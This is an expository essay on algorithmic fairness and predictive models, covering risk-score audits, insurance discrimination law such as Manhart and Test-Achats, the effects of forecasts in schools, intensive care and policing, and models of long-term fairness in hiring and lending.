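The bank's model reduces the error by 0.04. Group membership alone accounts for 0.01 of that, and the other 0.03 comes from what else the bank knows about applicants. If the score is calibrated within each group, this 0.03 equals the average squared distance between each applicant's score and the average score in their group. An outside auditor can then test a secret model using only its scores and the background variables, without any repayment records.

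If a model predicted no better than the background variables alone, the bank could shuffle the scores among applicants with the same background and predict just as well. Hardt and Kim argue that calling them individual risk scores would then be misleading.

Hardt and Kim tried the method on American surveys that interview the same people repeatedly, so that the facts used for prediction clearly came before the outcome. In one survey, which covered 28,512 people in 2019, the task was to predict from an early interview whether a person would use medical care more than three times that year, counting visits to doctors, nights in hospital and similar events. Models given only demographic facts, such as age, race, education and language, predicted this almost as well as models given everything in the data, including people's health and jobs. This held for three kinds of model. In a second survey,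 with 39,720 records, background variables also contributed substantially to predictions of whether a household's income would be more than three times the poverty line.

The number of prior convictions seemed to account for all of the COMPAS score's predictive power. Unlike a place of birth, a conviction usually reflects something the person did, as well as how the police and courts behaved. The COMPAS result is therefore better evidence that courts could replace the tool with a simple count of prior convictions than that the tool judges people by their origins.

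Hardt and Kim acknowledge that choosing the background variables is partly a moral question. The bank's model does fairly well when group is the only background variable. But if employers kept B's members out of steady jobs, an auditor might count job history as background too, and much more of the score would then reflect other people's conduct. The tests are most useful for deciding where to act. Hardt and Kim cite a study of Wisconsin's public schools, where accurate forecasts of which pupils would drop out relied mainly on the pupils' surroundings, such as how many children at the school qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. That is a reason to spend money on whole schools instead of singling out pupils.

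### Lowering the risk instead of scoring it

In *Interventions over Predictions* (2017), Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues make a similar argument about courts. In the 1970s, developers of risk tools began to rely on facts such as age and criminal history, which predict reoffending but nobody can change. A judge can use a high score based on these facts to decide against releasing someone, but not to work out what would make release safer. Later tools added facts such as unemployment and drug use, which predicted reoffending less well but might change with treatment. Barabas and colleagues think developers never adapted their statistical methods to the new purpose of guiding treatment. Unemployed defendants may reoffend more often, but that alone does not show that finding one of them a job would help. Barabas and colleagues want researchers to use machine learning to look for possible causes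 of crime, and then test them.

Barabas and colleagues cite research that found that high bail, which often keeps people in jail until trial, increases later reoffending. A court that sets high bail because of a high risk score may therefore increase the risk. Wang and colleagues report that reminding defendants of their court dates, an inexpensive alternative, makes them less likely to miss a hearing.

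Reminders will not stop a defendant who intends to threaten a witness, and the judge still has to decide whether to release him. Money for more expensive help is also limited. The imaginary city with $10,000 for rides to court needed forecasts to decide who should get them. Barabas and colleagues are right that courts should look first for ways to reduce risk, but courts that do this will often still need forecasts, though for a different purpose.

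Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, worry about who decides the purpose of sentencing. A sentence should prevent further crimes by the offender, deter other people, rehabilitate the offender and be a just punishment. Only the first aim has a convenient measure, the reoffending rate. When judges receive a precise risk score and nothing comparable for the other aims, they may give more weight to preventing reoffending. That would change sentencing policy without any legislature having debated it. Green and Hu therefore want democratic deliberation about whether to adopt such tools, as well as technical analysis of how they perform.

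People who hold this view agree with supporters of fair-world training that an accurate score can still be unjust. They think such a score leads courts to punish Black defendants for the segregation, police brutality and poor public services that helped cause their higher rates of reoffending.

In *Algorithmic injustice*, the cognitive scientist Birhane (2021) argues that data scientists should put understanding before prediction. She draws on Black feminist thought and on *ubuntu*, an African philosophy in which people become who they are through their relations with others. On her view, researchers who find a pattern in the data should ask why it exists, starting with the people it harms most, who are often best placed to recognise an injustice. The bank's analysts would ask B's lower-band applicants about their working lives, and might learn that employers had refused to hire them, which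 is not in any repayment record. The bank would still not know whether to approve the next application, and Birhane says openly that she is offering criticism and not solutions.

### Forecasts as warnings

Wendy Chun, a media scholar at Simon Fraser University, would keep the models and change what people do with them. In her 2022 interview with The Good Robot, *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun on Facebook ‘Friendship’ and Predicting the Future*, she points out that developers test their models on past data. If a company's past hiring was sexist, a model has to make sexist predictions to count as accurate. She compares this with climate models, which show a likely future so that people will prevent it. A hiring model that favours men could likewise serve as a warning of what will happen if the company carries on as before.

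The comparison with climate projections helps clarify who should act on a forecast. Climate projections are meant for people who can cut emissions. A company usually uses a hiring score against the applicant, who did not cause the pattern it reflects and can't change it. Under Chun's proposal, the forecast would go to the managers instead.

Chun's comparison with climate models works less well as a guide to what the managers should do. Climate models include physics, so scientists can run them with higher or lower emissions and compare the results. A hiring model that has only learned which applicants past managers preferred can't show whether anonymous applications or different interviewers would help. Chun also says climate models have failed if their predictions come true, but a projection for high emissions can be correct even if the world cuts emissions and avoids that future. Social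 forecasts would make better warnings if they also specified the conditions they depend on, which requires the causal research Barabas and colleagues recommend.

### A right against a true generalisation

Evidence that a particular forecast does more good than harm could, at least in theory, satisfy all of these critics. It could not have answered the Black activists of the 1880s, because they claimed equal insurance terms as a right. Courts have since accepted a version of that claim for women and men.

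*City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a pension fund that relied on a correct forecast. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had found from mortality tables and its own experience that its female employees would live a few years longer on average than its male employees, so their pensions would cost more. It therefore made women pay about 15% more into the fund than men on the same wage.

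The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex. The Court accepted that women live longer on average, but noted that many women die younger than the average man. Such a woman would have taken home less pay throughout her career to fund extra years of retirement she never had. Nobody could know in advance who these women would be. The Court held that the law protects each woman as an individual, so a true generalisation about women did not justify charging every woman more.

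The department objected that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court replied that whenever insurers group people, those at lower risk subsidise those at higher risk, and that nobody had thought it unfair for healthy employees to subsidise unhealthy ones. The subsidy was fairly small. If everyone earned the same and a woman's pension cost 115 for every 100 that a man's cost, an equal contribution of 102.5 would cover them all. Men would pay 2.5% more than before, and women about 11% less.

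The Court refused to order refunds because unexpected bills could have endangered pension funds. In 1983, in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris*, it extended the rule to plans that charged women the same as men but paid them smaller monthly pensions. Both rulings applied to employers, so insurers that sold annuities directly to the public could still generally charge by sex.

The European Union's Court of Justice went further in the *Test-Achats* case of 2011. A 2004 directive had required equal premiums and benefits for women and men, but let member states exempt insurers that could show with accurate statistics that sex was a determining factor in the risk. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Court relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits sex discrimination, and on the directive's statement that equal treatment meant not using sex to calculate premiums.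 The Court found that an exemption with no end date worked against that aim. It ruled this way despite opposition from several governments, the Council of the EU and the European Commission, according to another firm, HFW. Clifford Chance's *Client briefing on Test-Achats case judgment* (2011) says insurers had until 21 December 2012 to stop using sex to set premiums or benefits.

The Court held only that legislators who had adopted equality as their aim could not allow exceptions to it forever. It didn't dispute the insurers' statistics or say that every group difference in price is unjust. The Commission's guidelines later that year allowed insurers to keep using factors correlated with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, if those factors affect risk in their own right. A man whose car had a large engine could therefore still pay more than a woman whose car had a small one.

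Equal treatment does not always help the group reformers want to help. Young women tend to have fewer serious car accidents than young men, so charging both the same price raises the women's premiums. Someone who supports *Test-Achats* as a matter of right has to accept this, but someone who wants to improve women's position might prefer equal pensions and unequal car premiums.

Every judgement about a stranger relies on some generalisation, so the right can exclude only particular ones. Its supporters therefore need to explain why it excludes sex when insurers may still use age. One answer is that everyone who lives long enough passes through each age, so young drivers who pay more now will pay less later, while a difference based on sex lasts for life.

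### Which predictors people accept

Accuracy alone rarely persuades people that a predictor is fair. In *Predicting the past*, Innerarity (2023) mentions a model that calculated higher survival odds for first-class passengers on the *Titanic*. An insurer that followed it would charge poorer passengers more, which he calls socially absurd. He also describes a company that cut a customer's credit limit because other people who used the same shops had poor repayment records.

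The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied a real dispute of this kind in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019). American car insurers had begun to set premiums partly by customers' credit histories. These predict insurance claims, but it is unclear why. Kiviat found that policymakers wanted an explanation as well as a correlation. They were more comfortable with the practice when they could see bad credit as a sign of careless behaviour, and they objected when it seemed to result from bad luck. Many states let insurers keep using credit histories but made allowances for people whose finances had suffered from events such as serious illness, divorce or job loss.

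The policymakers were asking what people deserved, not how many claims they would make. The allowances make premiums less accurate if bad credit predicts accidents equally well whatever caused it, but more accurate if it predicts them only because people who are careless with money also drive carelessly. The policymakers did not need to know which was true, because they thought it wrong to charge someone more for having been ill. The women in *Manhart* had also done nothing to deserve a higher charge, but the Court protected them because of their sex, not because they were blameless. A right based on responsibility would protect more people than the ruling did, but it would be much harder to apply, since insurers would have to investigate why each customer missed a payment.

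### Judges and simple rules also predict

Critics of predictive models have to say what should replace them. A judge who never sees a risk score will still form an opinion about whether a defendant will flee, and Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased. Fixed rules have faults too, because officials seldom test whether a rule achieves its purpose and well-organised groups can lobby for favourable treatment. If releasing New York's defendants in order of forecast risk really would cut the jail population by 42%, refusing on principle to use forecasts keeps people in jail who could be released.

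Part of the reply is that complicated models often have little advantage. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did, and other research in which formulas simple enough to use by hand matched machine learning on a range of tasks. This is a good argument against secret or complex scores but not against prediction itself, since a formula that staff can work out by hand still produces a forecast.

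Barabas and colleagues answer that the important question is which conditions of release would reduce the risk, and that courts should not be comparing judges with models. The 42% estimate compares forecasts with judges' existing decisions, not with a system that had abolished cash bail and sent everyone reminders. But the objection partly holds, because even in that system a judge would have to identify the few defendants who are too dangerous to release.

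Rules can also serve purposes that a forecast leaves out. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities did not rank people by their individual risk of death. They used broad categories such as age, which predicts that risk, but they also put health workers near the front. Wang and colleagues see this partly as a reward for the danger those workers had faced. People could argue about the order and work out roughly when their turn would come. Forecasts helped shape the categories but did not settle the order. Defenders of accurate forecasts could accept this arrangement, since they also want people to debate values openly, but they would want to know how many more people died because the categories were broad.

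Wang and colleagues also suggest partial lotteries, which choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. These make sense when nobody can predict who will do best, which may be true of many jobs. Narayanan notes that traditional interviews are not very effective either, so an employer might lose little by choosing at random among qualified applicants. A bank would lose more. If the bank in the lending example drew its 100 borrowers at random from all 200 applicants, about 70 would repay, and it would lose 50 units instead of earning 50.

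The burden of proof is harder to assign than Wang and colleagues suggest. A court that rejects a model because its developers can't show that it is accurate, fair and open to challenge will usually go back to relying on its judges, who never had to pass such a test. Every method a court might use should have to meet the same standard, and it would be hard to show that cash bail does.

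## Do predictions and depictions change what people go on to do?

An aspirational prediction can do good only if somebody acts on it. If a school raises a student's forecast but her teachers treat her as before, the new figure is only less accurate than the old one. Researchers have measured the effects of forecasts and pictures in schools, intensive care units and online searches. Some effects are large and many are small. A gloomy forecast sometimes does more good than a hopeful one.

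### Teachers who expect a degree

If a teacher expects a student to finish college and she does, the teacher may have encouraged her or may simply have predicted correctly. *Teacher Expectations Matter* (Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang, 2020) separated these explanations using a US government survey that followed a national sample of tenth-graders into their twenties. The survey asked each student's English teacher and mathematics teacher how far they expected the student to go in education. The analysis covered about 6,000 students.

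Suppose two students have similar grades, test scores and family backgrounds, and each student's English teacher expects them to get a degree. The first student's mathematics teacher agrees, but the second's does not. If the students really are alike, the difference in expectations comes from the teachers. If students like the first then finish college more often, the extra optimism probably helped. Papageorge and colleagues formalise this idea with a measurement error model, which treats each teacher's expectation as the student's real prospects plus the teacher's own error. Expectations can predict outcomes because teachers foresee students' real prospects, but only the teachers' influence can explain why their errors also predict outcomes.

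A 10% rise in teachers' expectations raises college completion by an estimated 1.2% (an elasticity of 0.12). If 500 of 1,000 students would otherwise get a degree, about 506 would with the higher expectations.

Teachers were too optimistic on average, and this seems to have helped their students. Suppose a teacher expects 60 of her 100 students to get a degree, but only 50 will. If she lowered her forecast by a sixth, to 50, about one fewer student would get a degree on this estimate. White teachers were less over-optimistic about Black students, so Black students got less of this benefit. If a school trained its teachers to be equally accurate about everybody, that gap would close, but all its students would lose the benefit.

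The estimate would be too high if one teacher often knew something relevant that the other did not, such as that a student had started working much harder at mathematics. It also describes ordinary differences between teachers who see their students every week, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a number on a computer screen, or about what would happen if a school forecast success for everyone.

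### Forecasts of death after cardiac arrest

Many cardiac arrest patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. If the doctors expect severe brain damage, they and the family may agree to withdraw life support, and the patient usually dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, an imaginary 62-year-old patient who dies this way. The decision may well have been reasonable, but if the forecast was wrong, nobody will find out. *Burying our mistakes* reports that as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment.

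As in the radiotherapy example, these deaths then seem to confirm the forecasts. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) had 38 specialists review 1,431 deaths at one American centre to estimate how often the forecasts might have been wrong. Most of these patients had died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological outlook, and the rest from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. A few specialists independently estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 64% of cases at least one of them put it at 1% or more, and in 16% all of them did.

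A 1% chance is a very low threshold. At 10%, at least one specialist saw a chance in 14% of cases, and all of them did in only 18 of the 1,431. The specialists also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. They disagreed about many of these patients, and we can't tell from the review how many would have lived.

Hospitals that rarely withdraw treatment provide better evidence. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 497 patients from two international trials. Doctors had withdrawn these patients' life support for neurological reasons at least three days after cardiac arrest. The researchers matched as many of them as they could with similar patients in South Korea and Italy whose treatment had continued. For each patient, they counted the signs of a poor outcome listed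 in European guidelines, such as abnormal brain activity.

No patient with two or more of these signs had recovered well after six months in any of the groups, so the forecast was right whether or not doctors acted on it. But outcomes differed widely between the groups when all matched patients were counted, including those with one sign or none. Of 298 patients whose doctors withdrew treatment, at most one recovered well, compared with 55 of the 298 matched Korean patients. In the comparison with Italy, 43 of 166 matched patients recovered well.

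The difference may be partly due to the matching, because doctors choose whose treatment to withdraw and may have noticed something at the bedside that is missing from the data. Even so, Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that up to 18% of the patients with an uncertain outlook might have survived in good condition if treatment had continued.

A smaller study supports the finding about clear cases. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients in Germany who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A third of them had a good outcome a year later, but none of those with two or more bad signs within the first two weeks did. The researchers excluded patients whose treatment was withdrawn early, but those patients'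 test results resembled those of patients who fared badly.

This evidence doesn't justify forecasting recovery for everybody. Of the 298 matched Korean patients, 41 survived with severe disability, compared with about four of those whose treatment ended. Some families would accept that risk for an 18% chance of a good recovery, and others would not. To make that choice, they need doctors to tell them that the outlook is uncertain, rather than give them a hopeful or hopeless forecast.

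### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Schools use forecasts of failure to try to prevent it. From 2012 to 2023 Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. School staff could see the estimate and a label of low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the system's forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-graders.

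The system ranked students well. Nearly 97% of those with a low-risk label graduated on time, as did 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. To test whether the labels themselves had any effect, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. In most cases, a student got the high-risk label if the estimated chance of graduating was below about 75.5%. Students at 75.4% and 75.6% are almost identical, but staff were told to give the first one priority for help. If students just below the cut-off graduate more often than those just above it, the label is the likely reason.

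| Change of label | Students compared | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be valuable, roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the interval includes zero, so the label may have had no effect. The comparison also covers only students near the cut-offs, so it provides little evidence about those at greatest risk.

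If the label did help, a pessimistic forecast improved the outcome, which is the reverse of what happened with the teachers. This is probably because the two forecasts prompt different behaviour. A teacher who expects little of a student may put in less effort, whereas a counsellor who sees a warning may arrange tutoring. The same label could both discourage effort and prompt help. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee student, who said of such labels that "you're not even giving them a chance". The 4.8 points would be the net effect after any such discouragement.

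The scores were also much too low. Among students who graduated at a rate of 80%, white students had scores of around 35% and non-white students around 60%. Successful help can make forecasts look too pessimistic, as home visits did with the hospital forecasts, but help that adds about 5 points can't explain errors of 45 and 20 points. Because of these errors, a school that worked through the list from the lowest score would reach white students before non-white students at equal risk.

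Nobody knows what help the students received. Liu and colleagues note that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. A weak result could therefore mean that staff ignored the warnings, that they had nothing useful to offer, or that the help they gave didn't work.

Randomised trials elsewhere have been inconclusive. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran one with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which roughly half the schools adopted a warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that chronic absence fell slightly after a year, with no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that such systems can also reduce course failure. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results, and neither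 trial shows whether more students graduated.

Wisconsin might have achieved as much without individual forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues trained a second model that used only facts about schools and districts, then compared the 11% of students with the lowest scores from each model. Of the students picked by the individual model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those picked by the school model. If help raised the graduation rate by 5 percentage points in either group, 50 more of every 1,000 students helped would graduate, whichever model the state used. The school model would miss struggling students in good districts, though schools there have fewer such students and more staff time for each.

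### Police patrols and the crimes they find

Some forecasts change the data recorded about an outcome without changing the outcome. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues used a mathematical model, not a field study, to analyse software that sends police to wherever past data show the most crime.

An urn of coloured balls, one colour for each neighbourhood, can model how police decide where to patrol. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. Suppose the urn starts with 60 balls for neighbourhood A and 40 for B because police used to patrol A more, although both have the same amount of crime. A's expected share of future patrols is then 60%, however much data the police collect. If A has even slightly more crime,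 say 11 incidents for every 10 in B, its share of patrols will eventually approach 100%.

Ensign and colleagues also found a remedy. When police find a crime, the corrected model draws a second ball and adds a new one to the urn only if the second ball is of the other colour. This makes each discovery count for less in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood. In the example, A's share of patrols then settles at 11 out of 21, or about 52%. Crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback but do not remove it without such a correction.

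In the model, residents commit the same number of crimes wherever the police go, so the model is not evidence that a more hopeful forecast would reduce crime. It supports the view that models should describe the world as it is, because the remedy makes the police's picture of crime more accurate. Real patrols might deter crime, or arrests might increase it by causing people to lose their jobs, but measuring either effect would take a field experiment.

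### Pictures of people at work

Image search results for "chief executive" may affect who people think does the job, even when they aren't looking for a forecast. In 2015 Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson compared Google's image results for a range of occupations with US employment figures and found that the results slightly exaggerated existing gender differences. The gap was large for chief executives, with women making up 11% of the people pictured and 27% of those in the job.

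They then ran an experiment in which participants estimated the share of women in an occupation. Two weeks later, participants saw image search results in which the researchers had altered the share of women, and then estimated again. The pictures accounted for about 7% of the second estimate. With that weighting, someone who correctly believed that 27% of chief executives were women, and then saw equal numbers of women and men, would raise their estimate to about 28.6%. Aspirational pictures would therefore mislead this person very little, but they would also do little to change the person's mind.

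People also rated a set of image results more highly when it matched the stereotype for the job, and they saw a person of the expected gender as more competent and professional. A search company that shows users what they rate highly will therefore tend to preserve or exaggerate the stereotype.

Pictures seem to have more influence when people know little about a job. In 2022 Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio published experiments with nearly 400 Americans on obscure occupations such as peruker (wig-maker). Participants at first assumed that people in these jobs were more likely to be men. Some then saw pictures that showed about 90% men, like the results of a Google search for "person" in countries with high gender inequality. Others saw about equal numbers of men and women, as in results from more equal countries. Afterwards, only the first group still made the assumption. The second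 group also chose more evenly between a man and a woman when asked whom they would hire for the job. These choices were hypothetical, and people may choose differently when they are actually hiring.

In *Online Images Amplify Gender Bias* (2024), Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues randomly assigned 450 Americans to search Google for images of occupations, written descriptions of them, or unrelated things. Those who searched for images of occupations afterward had stronger associations between gender and occupation than those who read text, and a test of implicit bias still showed an effect three days later.

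In 2025 Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed people images of financial managers made by the text-to-image program Stable Diffusion, most of them of white men. Afterwards, participants more often picked a white man from a set of faces as the most likely financial manager. In another study from that year, Nouar AlDahoul, Talal Rahwan and Yasir Zaki found that sets of generated faces that included different races and both sexes reduced people's biases, while unmixed sets increased them. Telling participants that a computer had made the faces did not change these effects.

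That last result bears on the worry that aspirational pictures work only by deception. But telling viewers that a picture is artificial does not tell them that the mix of people in it is better than reality, and they might discount a picture that came with that second notice. The experiments also measured beliefs and imagined choices, mostly within minutes or days, so they do not show whether girls who see more women engineers in pictures are more likely to become engineers.

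### Testing a hopeful forecast against an accurate one

Effects are largest when a case is uncertain and one decision determines the outcome, as with the coma patients who had few bad signs. They are small when a forecast or picture competes with years of other influences, or with what people already know. When no one can change the outcome, as seems to have been true for patients with two or more bad signs, a hopeful forecast is simply wrong. This supports a narrower proposal than aspirational prediction in general, because an institution has reason to depart from the record only where it is truly unsure of the outcome and can affect it.

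No study described here randomly assigned decision-makers to receive either an accurate forecast or a hopeful one about similar people while keeping the available help the same. In the Wisconsin comparison, the label and the priority for help changed together, and the teachers' expectations were not randomly assigned.

A state like Wisconsin could run the missing experiment. It has about 65,000 students in each grade, and about 7,000 of them would be labeled high-risk. The state could offer those 7,000 the same tutoring, randomly choose whether each student's teachers see an accurate forecast, a more hopeful one or none, and compare how many students graduate in each group. If 70% would graduate anyway, about 1,250 students per group would give the state an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 1 point, which is closer to what the research on teachers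 suggests, would take about 33,000 students per group, or roughly fourteen years of high-risk students. Because teachers talk to each other, the state would probably have to assign whole schools rather than individual students, which would require even more students.

The hopeful group's teachers would also be acting on a figure that the state knew was wrong. The state could avoid this by forecasting graduation with and without tutoring, as the hospital could with home visits. But it would first have to record which students got tutoring and test whether the tutoring itself helped them.

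## Does imposing equality now lead to equality later?

An institution can impose equal results directly, by hiring or lending at the same rate in both groups, instead of relying on an optimistic forecast. The hope is that the groups then become equal in fact. The institution can eventually drop the rule if they do, but otherwise it must keep the rule indefinitely or let the gap return. Research on long-term fairness, which evaluates decisions by how they change groups over time, consists mostly of mathematical models. These models give opposite answers, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what happens to people after an institution accepts them.

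### When a quota weakens the reason to train

The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury built an early model of the problem in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). Employers in the model cannot see whether a worker has trained for a skilled job, so they rely on an imperfect test. Workers train if the gain from a better chance of getting the job exceeds the cost of training. They belong to two groups that have the same abilities and training costs, and differ only in what employers believe about them.

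An invented example shows how such a belief can sustain itself. Suppose the job is worth 100 to a worker. Trained workers pass the test clearly 40% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Untrained workers get an unclear result 20% of the time and otherwise fail. In each group, training costs less than 30 for a fifth of workers, between 45 and 75 for half, and more than 100 for the rest. Employers hire people with unclear results only if at least half of them are likely to be trained.

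If employers believe that 70% of a group has trained, they hire people with unclear results. Training then raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 20% to 100%. That increase is worth 80, which is enough for 70% of the group to train. If employers believe that only 20% has trained, they reject everyone with an unclear result. Training then raises the chance from zero to 40%. That increase is worth 40, which is enough only for the 20% whose training costs least. Employers' beliefs are correct in both cases, and an accurate model trained on their records would give the same estimates.

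Suppose employers hold the higher belief about group A and the lower one about group B, so they hire 76% of A's workers and 8% of B's. A new law then requires equal rates. If employers respond by treating B's unclear test results as they treat A's, 70% of B's workers will train, and employers will soon hire at equal rates even without the law. But if A is much larger than B, employers may find it cheaper to keep hiring 76% of A and fill B's share by also hiring most of the B workers who fail the test. An untrained worker in B then has a 70% chance of getting the job. Training raises that chance by only 30 percentage points, so four-fifths of the group still doesn't train. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. Employers continue to believe, correctly, that B's workers are less qualified, so the quota must be permanent to keep hiring rates equal.

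The quota fails here because it changes how many of B's workers get jobs without making training more worthwhile. In this example, a subsidy of 40 for B's training costs would do better. It would lead 70% of the group to train even while employers still rejected workers with unclear results, and it could stop once employers noticed that more of the group had trained.

*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2018) proposes a parity rule that preserves workers' incentive to train. Workers in the model start in temporary jobs, where firms must hire from both groups at equal rates, and then compete for permanent jobs, where firms may choose freely on the basis of past performance. Because a temporary job doesn't guarantee a good career, workers still have a reason to train. Hu and Chen also assume that training is cheaper for members of a group with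 a better record. As more of B's members get the chance to perform well, B's record improves, training becomes cheaper for later members, and the market moves towards an equilibrium in which both groups do equally well. Firms then no longer need the parity rule. Under some market conditions, this equilibrium leaves some people better off than group-blind hiring would, and nobody worse off.

This depends on whether B's members mainly lacked a chance to show what they could do. If bad schools have left many of them unable to do the entry-level work, equal hiring will add failures to the group's record, and the same feedback will raise training costs.

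### What a loan does to the borrower's credit score

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how equal lending affects the people who get the loans. In its main experiment, a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score, a default subtracts 150, and a refusal has no effect. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the expected change in score is 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*), or 225*p* − 150, which is zero when *p* is about 67%.

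The bank in the lending example breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying. An upper-band borrower, with a 90% chance, gains 52.5 points on average and earns the bank 0.5. A lower-band borrower, with a 50% chance, loses 37.5 points on average and costs the bank 1.5. Between 67% and 80%, the borrower gains on average but the bank loses. At 70%, for example, the borrower gains 7.5 points and the bank loses 0.5.

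Liu and colleagues plot the average change in a group's scores against the share of the group that gets loans, and call this an outcome curve. The curve rises while the bank is accepting people who are likely to benefit, then peaks and falls, eventually below zero. The curve for group B, which has 25 upper-band and 75 lower-band applicants, is as follows:

| Loans to B's 100 applicants | Average change in score across B | Bank's profit on these loans |
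|---|---|---|
| 25 | +13.1 | 12.5 |
| 45 | +5.6 | −17.5 |
| 60 | 0 | −40 |
| 75 | −5.6 | −62.5 |
| 100 | −15 | −100 |

A bank that cares only about profit makes 25 loans to B, which is at the top of this curve. It lands there partly because the example has only two bands, but Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-seeking bank never lowers a group's average score if a default is relatively worse for the bank than for the borrower. That condition holds here because a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, but lowers the borrower's score by only twice as much as repayment raises it. The condition can fail for a lender that charges high interest. If the bank earned 3 on each repaid loan, it would lend to anyone with at least a 57% chance of repaying, and it would profit from some borrowers whose scores would fall on average.

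Even when profit-seeking does no harm in this sense, it doesn't produce equality. The bank's 75 loans to A raise that group's average by 39.4 points, so the gap between the groups grows by about 26 points in one round.

The effect of demographic parity depends on the sizes of the groups. When A and B each have 100 applicants, the most profitable way for the bank to equalise its lending is to cut A's loans from 75 to 25. The gap stops growing, but B gains nothing. If A instead has 500 applicants in the same proportions, good loans to A are too valuable to give up. The bank therefore lends to 75% of both groups, and B's average score falls by 5.6 points. Small minorities are thus most at risk from a rule meant to protect them, as in Coate and Loury's model.

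Equality of opportunity, which requires equal rates of acceptance among people who would repay, is not always safer. With 500 applicants in A, the bank would have to lend to about 81 of B's members to satisfy it, and B's average would fall by about 8 points. Liu and colleagues found that either rule, parity or equality of opportunity, can do harm where the other helps. If the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one is shifted downwards, and repayment rises steadily with the score, equality of opportunity is the more cautious rule. It can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group when that group is very unequal internally, so that the bank already accepts nearly all of its good borrowers and can equalise the rates only by accepting fewer.

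Liu and colleagues tested the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity led to so much lending to Black borrowers that their average score fell. Equality of opportunity and profit-seeking changed that average by about the same amount, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank lent cautiously enough that neither equality rule did harm.

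Equality rules also do better when the bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay. If 80% of B's lower band would in fact repay, each loan to them would add 30 points on average and the bank would break even. The harm in the table comes from lending to people who are likely to default. The case for parity is therefore much stronger when the records make a group look less likely to repay than it is than when they accurately reflect the effects of an injustice.

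Liu and colleagues suggest aiming at the outcome directly. The bank would decide how much profit to give up, then choose the loans that raised B's average score the most within that limit. Suppose better records showed that 30 of B's lower-band applicants had a 70% chance of repaying. Lending to them would cost the bank 15 units and raise B's average by a further 2.25 points. By contrast, the 20 loans picked at random from the whole lower band would lower B's average by 7.5 points. The bank's price of 3 units per good borrower leaves out this harm, so it makes those loans look better than they are.

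### What changes over many rounds

Liu and colleagues follow borrowers through one round of lending. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues simulated many rounds and found that analyses of a single round did not reliably predict long-run effects. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-Term Qualification?* (2020), Xueru Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion mathematically. In their model, acceptance can help people become qualified, as a first job does, or make them less likely to try, as in Coate and Loury's patronising equilibrium. The same equality rule can narrow or widen the gap between groups, depending on which effect is stronger and on how group membership affects the features available to the predictive model.

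People who are often refused may also stop applying. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a lending simulator with 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on census income data. Men start out wealthier. People apply more often when their group is richer and when the lender has recently approved others like them. The lender learns how its decisions affect future applications. The table shows averages over ten runs for a lender that pursued only profit and for lenders that were also penalized for a gap between the sexes.

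| What the lender tried to equalise | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's gain in wealth for each unit gained by women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Approval rates among people who would repay | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Average wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

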